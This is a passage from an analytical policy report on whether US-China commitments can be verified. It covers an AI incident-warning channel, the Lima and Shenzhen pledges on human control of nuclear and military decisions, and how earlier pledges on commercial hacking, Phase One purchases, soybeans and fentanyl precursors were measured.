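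Deception is harder to deal with. A government could launch a cyberattack and then report it as an accident, or send a false alarm to get the other side to shut down its own hospitals. The receiver can check part of the story, such as whether the traffic stops when the sender claims to have shut the agent down. If a sender were caught lying, nobody would believe its next warning. But the checks could take hours, and Baptista and Chen describe cases in which leaders would have only minutes. A warning can't prove that the sender is innocent, so it is best treated as a reason to hold off retaliating while the receiver checks.

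Having a channel also makes a failure to warn look more suspicious. If the American developer had not noticed its agent, Washington would have no warning to send, and Beijing might conclude that Washington was hiding something. The remedy is to let the receiving country ask first whether a system belongs to the other side, as the 2013 arrangement with Moscow allowed. Bessent's public description mentions only alerts, so it is unclear whether either country could also use the channel to ask questions.

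### What outsiders could see

Both governments could show that the line works without revealing what passes over it. Outsiders could look for these signs:

- **Named contact points.** Each government names the office on duty and the hours it keeps. The telephone number can stay secret. This is easy to publish and also easy to fake, since a title on a website does not put anyone at a desk at 3 a.m.
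- **A published definition of an incident.** The two governments release matching texts in English and Chinese, preferably with examples. Developers would then know what to report, and journalists could ask why a particular accident did not lead to a warning.
- **Announced test calls.** Each side publishes the date of a test and how long the other took to acknowledge it. Tests at unannounced hours would be far better evidence than a call that both desks were expecting.
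- **Joint exercises.** Officials from both countries work through an invented case like the one above and publish its outline afterwards. This would test whether anyone has the authority to send a message, which a test call would not.
- **Later acknowledgement of use.** Months after a warning, both governments confirm its date and general subject. If only one confirms it, the claim is weaker but still useful.
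- **Yearly totals.** Washington published running counts of New START notifications without publishing the notifications themselves. The same could work here.

Test calls and exercises deserve the most weight, because they require people to do the job. They would also help interpret a year in which the governments report no warnings, which could mean either that nothing serious happened or that nobody used the line. California will provide another check from January 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services has to start publishing an annual summary of critical safety incidents, with the companies' names removed. If the summary described an incident that spread into China, reporters could ask the US government whether and when it warned China.

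## Human control of nuclear and other military decisions

A promise to keep people in charge of weapons would leave almost no traces, unlike an incident channel, which would leave some if anyone used it. The United States and China made one such promise in Lima in November 2024 and, according to one American official, another in Shenzhen two years later.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both affirmed that humans must keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's main readout, which appears beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has the same clause with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". The matching readouts are very good evidence that both governments made the pledge. According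 to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), China had never made such a statement before.

In the main American readout, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's main readout omits this, but *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a day later, includes it with "attitude" in place of "manner". So China had agreed to something that its main readout left out, a precedent that matters for Shenzhen.

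The nuclear clause covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind that decision. If AI software combining satellite and radar data wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a launch, the order would still comply with the clause because a human made the decision. American policy at the time went further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as those critical to executing it.

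The narrower wording may have been easier for Beijing to accept. At a briefing after the meeting, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text from a Seoul conference that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would not explain the change, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and he described the statement as a basic principle to build on. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement it.

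### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

In his CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, Bessent described the new understanding in three ways, all of which AsiaOne quotes:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These three promises differ in scope. The broadest would cover a drone's choice of which truck to attack. The last covers only the start of an operation, so a general could comply by ordering an offensive and then letting ten thousand drones choose their own targets for a month.

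China's readout doesn't confirm any of them. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He was talking about AI in general, and Xinhua presents this as his proposal. The same readout records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", so it could have listed military AI as agreed too.

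Xi's wording wasn't new either. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had told American visitors on 23 October that AI development should remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xinhua's longer Chinese text on the Shenzhen meeting adds that Trump named super intelligence, alongside farm goods and energy, as a field for closer cooperation. It lists four Chinese officials who attended, none from the armed forces, though the list ends with "and others".

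Searches in early December found no White House document or Chinese statement that backs Bessent's account. The lack of a White House document is more surprising, because Bessent called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip, and governments rarely fail to publicize those. The Lima precedent shows that an omission from a Chinese statement does not necessarily mean China refused to agree. But after Lima, the Foreign Ministry supplied the missing statement within a day, and this time the searches found none after two weeks.

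Most likely, Xi said something close to his published sentence, Trump agreed, and Bessent put it in military terms. Or the leaders may have discussed weapons in detail, and Beijing preferred not to publish that. Until a text appears, the understanding rests on one American official's description, and it would be wrong to quote it as a Chinese commitment. Bessent runs the Treasury, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth oversees the forces that would have to comply, so a matching statement from Hegseth would be stronger evidence than another interview with Bessent.

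### What "major" and "involved" could mean

Neither government has published a definition of a major military action. A nuclear strike must count as one, so the Shenzhen understanding would cover the subject of the Lima statement, although its word "involved" is weaker than Lima's "control". An invasion presumably counts too. It is unclear whether a single air strike or shooting down incoming missiles would. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

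The word "involved" causes even more trouble, for example when a warship is under missile attack. The figures here are invented but realistic. The ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 28 kilometres away, when it comes over the horizon. The missile travels at 900 metres a second, so it will hit in 31 seconds. The computer needs 5 seconds to confirm the detection. To destroy the missile at a safe distance, the ship must fire an interceptor no later than 18 seconds after the missile appears. That leaves 13 seconds for a decision, or 1.6 seconds per missile if eight arrive together.

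| Meaning of "involved" | What the officer does | One missile | Eight missiles | What would break the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each shot | Presses a key for every interceptor | Possible | Possible only by pressing without looking | Any shot without a key press |
| Supervising | Watches the computer fire and can stop it | Possible | Can stop everything, but can hardly pick out one mistaken target | Leaving the console unattended |
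| Setting rules in advance | Tells the computer that morning to fire at anything fast, low and inbound | Nothing further to do | Nothing further to do | Almost nothing, since somebody switched the system on |

No navy would accept a duty to approve each shot if complying might mean losing a ship. Both governments could avoid this problem by not treating self-defence as "major", but they haven't said that they do. Supervision works quite well for a ship but badly for a drone if the enemy has jammed its radio link, because nobody can then stop the drone.

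If setting rules in advance counts as human control, the pledge prohibits almost no existing weapon. Even a landmine would comply, because a person decides where to place it. So would the Harpy, a drone China bought from Israel in the 1990s that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. A person chooses the area and launches the drone but does not approve the particular radar it attacks.

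### Why outsiders cannot inspect compliance

Suppose the two governments did agree that an officer must approve every shot. An outsider still could not tell whether their forces obeyed.

Armed forces keep the software secret because an enemy who knew how a ship's computer recognises missiles could design one that the computer wouldn't recognise. Even a full copy of the code wouldn't show which of the three kinds of human involvement the crew uses, since the software might support all three and leave the choice to a setting. The crew could approve every shot while an inspector watched, then switch to automatic fire the next day. Nuclear missiles are much easier to monitor because silos take a long time to build and satellites can photograph them.

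Human approval can also be a formality. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the battery's software misclassified the jet as an enemy missile. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. A record of the shot would show that people were involved. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza had spent around 20 seconds on each target an AI system suggested before approving a strike. Israel's military disputed the magazine's account of how the system worked. If the report was right, those strikes would meet even the strictest of the three readings.

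Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial remedy in a 2013 paper on how to police a ban on autonomous weapons. An armed force would record each attack, including the operator's commands and what the operator could see. It would then compute a short code from the record, called a cryptographic hash, and lodge the code with an outside body. If another country challenged the attack, the force would have to produce the record. Any alteration would give a different code, so the force could not change the record without detection. This would keep the software secret and would reveal a shot that no operator ordered, provided that the force had recorded it honestly. It could not show whether the operator had thought about the decision. No US-China text includes a similar measure.

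For now, the best evidence of how humans control weapons in practice comes from accidents. The public learned how little time the Patriot crew had to decide because allied airmen died and Britain held an inquiry. China is less likely to publish the findings of such an inquiry.

### American rules

The published American rules on nuclear weapons are fairly strong. The president has the authority to order their use. A defence law passed by Congress in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear order. The law is good evidence of policy, and a later president cannot repeal it with a memorandum. Like the Lima statement, however, it does not stop AI from shaping what the president is told.

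For other weapons, the main text has been the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials, but systems that defend a crewed ship or base under an operator's supervision are exempt. American policy would therefore let the warship fire automatically.

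On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the White House fact sheet, the memorandum directs the Pentagon to update the directive, calls for AI systems that are "controllable" and keeps commanders accountable for their use. None of this settles what human involvement means, since a commander can be accountable for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

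The memorandum also rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25. Biden's officials had issued a framework with NSM-25 that banned agencies from using AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions, including the steps that inform them. The fact sheet does not mention nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether that ban still applies.

Lawyers and military writers expected looser rules for other weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a note from the American law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the new directive could radically change the country's approach to AI in war. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more modest update,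 though he too saw a gap, because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days. Removal of the phrase about human judgment would be much better evidence of American intentions than Bessent's remarks to CNBC.

Other public evidence suggests that the Pentagon wants to keep its options open. Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). On 30 November, less than two weeks after the Shenzhen summit, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous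 Warfare Command*). The command doesn't breach the understanding, since human officers will presumably run it, but the Pentagon evidently didn't see the understanding as a reason to slow down.

### China's papers and votes

China's written commitments go beyond Xi's sentence in Shenzhen. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations talks on weapons, it called on countries to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control at all times and ensure that people can halt them. That amounts to a requirement for human supervision, which the Harpy would have difficulty meeting once out of contact.

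China's definition of the weapons it would ban is much narrower. In a 2022 working paper for the same talks, it said an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon is one that is lethal, operates without human control for its entire task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expect. A weapon must meet all five criteria, so adding an off switch would exempt it. The paper is good evidence that China wants to be seen as supporting a ban, but the ban would hardly limit what the Chinese armed forces can build, because no army would want a weapon that met all five.

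Votes at the United Nations provide little evidence that either country is committed to human control. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, the United States voted for it and China abstained. In 2025 the United States voted against a similar resolution. In February 2026 both countries declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. This record suggests that neither wants other countries to write the rules. It doesn't prove that either is preparing to let machines make military decisions, since a government may decline to support such a text because it dislikes the forum or a single paragraph.

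China publishes much less than the United States about how its armed forces apply its policy. It has no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't track changes in policy by comparing versions. At its military parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. The display confirms that human control is a practical question for China, but observers can't tell from a drone's appearance whether someone has to approve its targets.

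### Whether the statements are worth having

The argument against such statements is that a promise is easy to make when nobody plans to break it and nobody could catch a government that did. Sullivan came close to conceding the first point when he said that there was no imminent risk, and military software is too secret for outsiders to detect a violation. An honest government and a dishonest one could therefore sign the Lima statement equally easily. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, reported at the time that it was not clear whether the statement would lead to anything more. By mid-2026, Asia Society still regarded it as the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI. Such statements could even do harm if they persuaded the public that the two governments had dealt with the problem.

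The case for these commitments is that they can influence people inside each government. A Chinese officer who opposes automating part of the nuclear command system can now cite Xi, and an American official can object that a proposal would contradict the president's statement. Later negotiators can also build on the existing wording, as Sullivan hoped.

The history of chemical weapons offers some support for this. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but provided no inspectors, and several countries violated it. The ban still helped to establish that such weapons were unacceptable, and in 1993 governments agreed on a convention that sends inspectors into chemical plants. The 1972 convention against biological weapons, which also has no inspectors, is a counterexample, because the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years.

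The Lima statement seems worth having on balance. Both governments published it, and the two militaries share an interest in keeping it on nuclear launch, since no leadership wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf. The temptation to cheat is much greater with drones and missile defences, where the faster side may win, so a promise alone is worth less there. The Shenzhen understanding would matter most for those weapons, but it has no agreed text. Publishing a text that defined "major" would be an easy next step, and the officers negotiating the crisis-communication memorandum could draft it. If the text required approval from someone of a named rank before each attack on a target with people in it, the understanding would at least prohibit something specific.

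## How earlier US-China pledges were measured

The AI pledges are recent, but outsiders have had years to check other promises between Washington and Beijing. Four are useful here: a 2015 pledge on hacking, the Phase One trade deal of 2020, the soybean purchases announced in 2025, and cooperation against drug trafficking. Outsiders could tell whether a government had kept its word in some cases, but are still arguing about others. Much depended on whether they had a baseline (a starting level from which to measure change) and figures that the government making the promise did not control.

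### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into computers to steal intellectual property for economic gain, or knowingly help others to do so. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. China's government would not have broken it by stealing the plans of an American fighter jet for its air force, but would have by stealing them for a Chinese airliner company.

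The agreement assigned responsibility much more clearly than the AI pledges do. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security were to lead a dialogue on cybercrime with a Chinese official of ministerial rank, first by the end of 2015 and then twice a year. They met in December 2015 and in June and December 2016, so the governments followed that part almost exactly. The agreement also provided for a hotline that either side could use if it thought the other was slow to help. Neither government has published a record of calls on it.

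Neither government published a count of thefts. The best figures came from FireEye, an American company that investigates break-ins for its customers. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful break-ins, 182 at American organisations and the other 80 across 25 countries. The number of break-ins active in a given month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

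Those two numbers make the pledge look more effective than the longer record suggests. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be abiding by it, but FireEye's records show that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made the pledge. FireEye gave several reasons for the decline. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. Researchers had exposed Chinese hacking units by name. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it was openly considering sanctions. FireEye also saw a further dip just before the visit, which it thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid embarrassment.

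The pledge may still have helped to keep the numbers down. NDTV reported that FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, thought all these pressures had contributed. But nobody could separate the effect of the pledge from that of the threats that preceded it.

FireEye's count had other weaknesses. It covered only networks the company could see, mostly its customers'. The blog emptywheel pointed out that the recent figures might rise as companies discovered break-ins that had started months or years earlier. But FireEye had little commercial reason to report a decline. Smaller and shorter attacks meant less work for its investigators, and that summer the company cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

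The biggest difficulty was that FireEye counted break-ins, while the pledge concerned the purpose of the theft. The company listed ten cases or groups of cases at corporations between late 2015 and mid-2016. Hackers had collected passwords, planted software that would let them return and, in a few cases, gathered files to remove. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave the network in any of the ten during that period. Several cases involved navigation technology or American military projects, which could interest an army as much as a company. FireEye conceded that it could not distinguish military from commercial theft without knowing what happened to the data afterwards.

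In June 2016, a senior Obama administration official said the US government was not ready to declare that China was fully complying, though the second round of talks had gone well, according to NDTV.

US officials later became more critical. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the 2015 agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The secretaries of state and homeland security said they were concerned that the hacking broke China's 2015 commitment. China denied the accusations.

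The charges and FireEye's count don't contradict each other. The pledge was absolute, so one proven state-supported theft would break it, even if total break-ins had fallen by 90 percent. An American prosecutor and a Chinese diplomat could therefore disagree about whether China had kept the pledge while both citing accurate facts.

### The Phase One purchases

The Phase One deal, which Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed in January 2020, was much easier to judge. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. The text listed the products covered and specified both countries' official trade statistics as the measure of purchases. The US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier were to oversee the deal.

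Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a research institute in Washington, tracked the purchases for both years. The promised increases over the 2017 level were $76.7 billion in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Bown*. The Cattle Range (2022), a livestock news site, gives the resulting totals.

| Billions of dollars | 2020 | 2021 | Both years |
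|---|---|---|---|
| Sales at the 2017 level | 151.2 | 151.2 | 302.4 |
| Promised increase | 76.7 | 123.3 | 200.0 |
| Total promised | 227.9 | 274.5 | 502.4 |

China bought $288.8 billion, which was $213.6 billion short of the $502.4 billion it had pledged (57%). The total was also $13.6 billion less than two years of sales at the 2017 level, so China bought none of the additional $200 billion. ABC 17 News' *China misses trade targets it promised to Trump* reported that Bown used data from the US Commerce Department. Others could use the same data to check his calculation.

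PIIE (2020), a progress report from October of the first year, already warned that Chinese imports of American goods were well below 2017 levels. A government that wanted to press China on its promise therefore had more than a year to do so.

The choice of baseline affected whether China appeared to have bought anything extra. American sales to China had fallen during the trade war, and by 2019 goods exports were $13.6 billion a year below the 2017 level, according to Bown's final tally, reproduced in WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*. If the negotiators had used 2019 as the baseline, and services had stayed the same, two years at the 2019 rate would have come to about $275 billion. The same purchases would then have exceeded the baseline by about $14 billion, which Chinese officials could have called progress. The text set 2017 as the baseline in advance,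 so neither side could choose a more flattering year afterwards.

The reason for the failure remained in dispute. The pandemic arrived within weeks of the signing, airlines were not taking Boeing's grounded 737 MAX, and most of the tariffs stayed in place. Bown thought the $200 billion target was unrealistic from the start. The promised increase for the second year was also more than 60% larger than for the first, which made it harder for China to catch up. The 57% figure still stands, but these circumstances affect how strongly it suggests bad faith.

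China clearly missed its purchase commitments under the Phase One deal. The deal allowed the United States to respond with tariffs, but the Biden administration imposed none over the shortfall. Trump's trade officials opened a formal investigation into China's compliance in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase deadline.

### Soybeans after Busan

After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the White House announced that China would buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of the year, and at least 25 million tonnes in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028. China had imported about 22 million tonnes from the United States in 2024, a fairly normal year, so the annual target was a modest increase.

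Bessent and He Lifeng were accountable for the deal because they ran the trade talks. The Chinese government had not confirmed the commitment when Fortune (2025) reported on the purchases at the end of December.

Farm Policy News' *China Soybean Buying Deadline Now February, Bessent Says* reported that in early December, before the first deadline had passed, Bessent gave the target date as the end of February, contradicting the White House's announcement. By the end of December China had bought about two thirds of the 12 million tonnes of soybeans. Hanrahan's *China Reaches 12 Million Ton US Soybean Purchase Pledge* says traders told Reuters that China reached the full amount in January. Transport Topics' *China’s Soy Purchases Hit 12 Million Tons to Meet US Pledge* reported that Bessent said on 20 January that He Lifeng had confirmed this to him.

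So China missed the published deadline and met the revised one early. This conclusion relies on unnamed traders and on one negotiator's report of what the other told him. Hoosier Ag Today's *China Quietly Hits Massive 12-Million-Ton US Soybean Buying Pledge Ahead of Schedule* reports that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had recorded just over 8 million tonnes by 8 January, though USDA's figures lag behind the market. Later shipments support the traders' account. *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026) reports that the United States exported 14.5 million tonnes to China in the year to September 2026, including 2.14 million in September, so about 12.4 million tonnes had been shipped by the end of August.

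Hanrahan reports that two state companies, Sinograin and COFCO, made all the purchases, while private Chinese processors kept buying cheaper soybeans from Brazil and Argentina. A free market would not have produced that pattern, so it is good evidence that Beijing took the pledge seriously, whatever it was willing to say in public.

The 25 million tonnes pledged for 2026 are harder to judge, even though soybeans are easy to count, mainly because the announcement did not define a purchase. *外媒：中国买家购入8至10船美国大豆，12月起开始装运* (闫, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers ordered eight to ten shiploads of about 65,000 tonnes each in mid-October 2026, for loading from December. An American official could count those beans in October, when the buyers ordered them, but export records will show them in December at the earliest, and many will not reach Chinese customs until 2027.

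Chinese customs recorded the arrival of 11.06 million tonnes of US soybeans in the first nine months of 2026, down 34% from a year earlier (Good, 2026, *US Soybean Shipments Rise as China Reports Higher Imports*). For October, the latest month available, the figures give only the value of imports, which was $89.9 million for the month and $5.51 billion for the first ten months (Prime, a Russian news agency, 2026, *Импорт Китаем соевых бобов в октябре просел более чем на треть*). At the average price for the first nine months, about $490 a tonne, October's imports would be roughly 180,000 tonnes. That would bring the ten-month total to about 11.2 million tonnes, or 45% of the target, with two months left.

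China could hardly import the remaining 13.8 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of December. *Importações de soja da China caem 7,7% em setembro* (Folha de S.Paulo, 2026) reported that a manager at a COFCO subsidiary expected total soybean arrivals of about 9.5 million tonnes a month that quarter. At that rate, the United States would have to supply 72% of arrivals, up from its 15% share in 2025.

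Counting orders gives a similar result. China owed 12 million tonnes under the first pledge and 12.4 million had been shipped by August, leaving about 0.4 million to count towards the second. *US Soybean Exports Gain Ground as Wheat Sales Lag* (Good, 2026) reports that, by 26 November, USDA had recorded sales to China of about 10.6 million tonnes for the season that began on 1 September. Together that makes 11 million tonnes, or 44% of the target. The total could be higher, because some beans sold to undisclosed destinations usually turn out to be for China.

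| Measure | Total | Share of 25 million tonnes | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals in China, January to October 2026 | About 11.2 million tonnes | 45% | Most of the beans were already counted towards the first pledge |
| Orders beyond the first 12 million tonnes, to 26 November | About 11 million tonnes | 44% | Leaves out undisclosed buyers |

*China Drives 80% Jump in U.S. Soybean Export Commitments* (Good, 2026) gives a much higher USDA figure of 17.2 million tonnes in "commitments" to China by 12 November. Commitments normally mean beans already shipped plus orders still waiting, so this figure should match the 10.6 million tonnes reported two weeks later, but it doesn't. The lower figure is more believable because it fits the 8.2 million tonnes that USDA had recorded at the end of October. Even the higher figure would leave China more than 7 million tonnes short.

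Yet according to Good, the Financial Times reported in early November that China was honouring its soybean commitments. In mid-October, Reuters had reported, in a story carried by Folha de S.Paulo, that China was more than halfway to its 25 million tonnes. The simplest explanation for the Reuters claim is that it includes arrivals from early in the year, which would count many of the same beans towards both pledges.

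The Financial Times may have used a different year. When Bessent spoke in January 2026, he said the United States was looking to "next year's 25 million tons". If he meant the farming season that started in September 2026, China has ordered over 40% of its quota in three months and is well ahead of schedule. The White House's announcement said 2026 but gave no start and end dates, which would have settled the question. A year ordinarily runs from January to December, and by that calendar China is heading for a large shortfall.

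China has also left itself room to miss its farm purchase targets. Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said in July that the two sides had set "guiding" targets for farm trade and that companies would buy according to market conditions, 闫 reported. On 5 November Beijing said that further farm purchases depended on the agreed tariff cuts, according to Good. American soybeans still face a 13% Chinese duty, and the tariff cuts negotiated by the Board of Trade do not cover them.

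Comparisons with the previous year add little, because trade was so disrupted in 2025 that almost any change from it is hard to interpret. China's imports of American soybeans rose from zero in September 2025 to only 361,000 tonnes in September 2026. In June they were down 20.6% on the year, while imports from Brazil were up 13.7%, according to *Brazil widens lead over US in China’s soybean market despite Trump-Xi deal* (Patrick, 2026).

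The United States shipped 2.14 million tonnes in September, but Chinese customs recorded only about half a million in September and October combined. A voyage of a month or more, plus time to unload, could explain the difference. If so, recorded arrivals should rise sharply in November and December.

The separate pledge of May 2026, to buy at least $17 billion a year of farm goods other than those soybeans, is doing worse. Huld notes in *The Xi-Trump Summit* that China's Commerce Ministry confirmed a plan to expand farm trade but not the amount. China's planned tariff cuts on American wheat, corn and sorghum could help it reach that amount, according to Good (2026) in *China’s US Soybean Buying Masks Broader Farm Trade Weakness*. Yet by early November, China's purchases of farm goods other than soybeans were heading for a seven-year low, and by November 26 USDA had recorded no wheat sales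 to China for the season, against about 390,000 tonnes a year earlier. The pledge looked exact in May, and American exporters can see that the orders are missing, but Beijing can reply that it never announced the figure.

### Arrests and the flow of drug chemicals

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. Criminal groups in Mexico make most of the American supply from precursor chemicals, many of which they buy from China. After the Busan meeting, the White House said China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and control exports of others worldwide. The United States halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

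On 10 November 2025 Chinese ministries announced that exporters would need a licence to send 13 listed chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada. This part of the pledge was easy to check because the notice was public, but the notice did not show whether fewer chemicals reached the people making fentanyl.

The official evidence of results from US-China drug cooperation is thin. According to the September 2026 outcomes list that Xinhua published, the two sides noted that cooperation between their drug and police agencies had produced "visible outcomes". They had jointly solved "multiple cases" involving precursors and new synthetic drugs, and caught dozens of suspects in the two countries. The list names no agency head as responsible. The police forces that make the arrests also count them, and the list gives no earlier figure to compare with "dozens", so readers can't tell whether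 arrests rose or fell.

An exact figure would not help much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police seized 50 kilograms of a chemical last year and 100 this year. At least two quite different things could have happened:

| | Chemical shipped | Share seized | Amount seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000 kg | 5% | 50 kg |
| This year, if the trade doubled | 2,000 kg | 5% | 100 kg |
| This year, if the trade halved and the police improved | 500 kg | 20% | 100 kg |

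Both governments would announce that seizures had doubled, even though 1,900 kilograms got through in the first case and only 400 in the second. Arrest counts don't show how much got through either, and they can fall because traffickers have stopped or because police have stopped pursuing them.

The flow can't be measured directly without knowing about the shipments that nobody caught, so outsiders have to infer it from the drug's price and purity on American streets. The US Drug Enforcement Administration found that the average purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 20% in 2023 to about 11% in 2024, which suggests that producers were short of some input. Provisional figures show that deaths from synthetic opioids fell from about 76,000 to about 48,000 over the same period. Chinese controls may have contributed, as may fighting between Mexican gangs and wider use of naloxone, which reverses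 overdoses. As with hacking, measuring from the peak would give the Busan promise too much credit, because both declines came before it.

Traffickers also change what they buy. In May 2019 China banned all variants of fentanyl as a class, as Xi had promised Trump the previous December. Direct shipments of the finished drug from China to the United States largely stopped, so China could reasonably claim to have kept its promise. But Mexican producers bought precursors instead, and American fentanyl deaths roughly doubled over the next three years. If chemists now replace the 13 listed chemicals with others, export licences could show full compliance while the supply of fentanyl stays the same.

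The US Supreme Court struck down the tariff in early 2026 on legal grounds, along with other tariffs, as Huld explains. The tariff therefore no longer measures American satisfaction with China's efforts on drugs, and its removal is not evidence of progress.

### What made a verdict possible

| Pledge | Was the promise measurable? | Data outside the promising government's control | Baseline | Result |
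|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Only partly, because it depended on the thief's purpose | FireEye's view of its customers' networks | None in the text, but FireEye had records from 2013 | Fewer break-ins; compliance disputed |
| Phase One, 2020 | Yes, in dollars and by product | US export statistics | 2017, written into the deal | Missed, at 57% of the total |
| First 12 million tonnes of soybeans | Yes, in tonnes | US export statistics, after a delay | Not needed, since the target was a total | Met by the revised deadline |
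| Soybeans for 2026 | In tonnes, but with no definition of a purchase | US export statistics | Not needed | Far behind by calendar year; on schedule by farming season |
| Drug precursors, 2025 | The licences, yes; the flow, no | Purity and deaths, which have many causes | None | Disputed |

Phase One was the only pledge with everything needed to measure it in place before its deadline, and the only one whose result nobody seriously contests. It was also the pledge that China missed by the widest margin. Good measurement does not make a government keep its promises, but without it China could have cited its billions of dollars of purchases as proof that the deal had succeeded.

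The hacking pledge shows the risk of judging the AI pledges by their meetings. Ministers were in charge of it and kept to its timetable, and it had a hotline. An observer who tracked only the meetings would have given it a nearly perfect rating at the end of 2016, but the United States eventually accused China of breaking it.

Of the 2026 AI pledges, the promise to hold another exchange in November is the most similar to the Phase One pledges. It specified a month and needed no baseline, because a meeting either happens or doesn't. But the governments didn't define "exchange", just as they hadn't defined "purchase" in Phase One, so whether they kept the promise depends on whether the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counts.

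The incident channel has a clear baseline because no such channel existed before. Outsiders could therefore tell whether the governments had opened one, but not whether it worked, because governments run both ends and outsiders have no data comparable to the American export figures. The proposal to share methods for testing models has neither a quantity nor a baseline. If an American delegation handed over a test in 2027, outsiders could not tell whether China already knew about it.

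The understanding on human control of military decisions most resembles the hacking pledge, since both are promises to refrain, but it is harder to verify. A company robbed by hackers could hire FireEye to investigate and publish the evidence for other experts to criticise, but the victim of an automated attack will rarely be able to examine the software that chose the target.

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill while the pledges are new. Before the channel opens, each government could publish how many serious AI incidents it knew of in 2026 and the definition it used to count them. Once the channel is open, response times in test calls would be a better measure of it than the number of warnings sent. Response times do not depend on how many accidents happen, and the first test would supply the baseline. The number of warnings would have the same defect as the number of drug arrests,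 because it could rise when accidents became more common or when officials became more honest about them.

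## What technical monitoring of AI development could show

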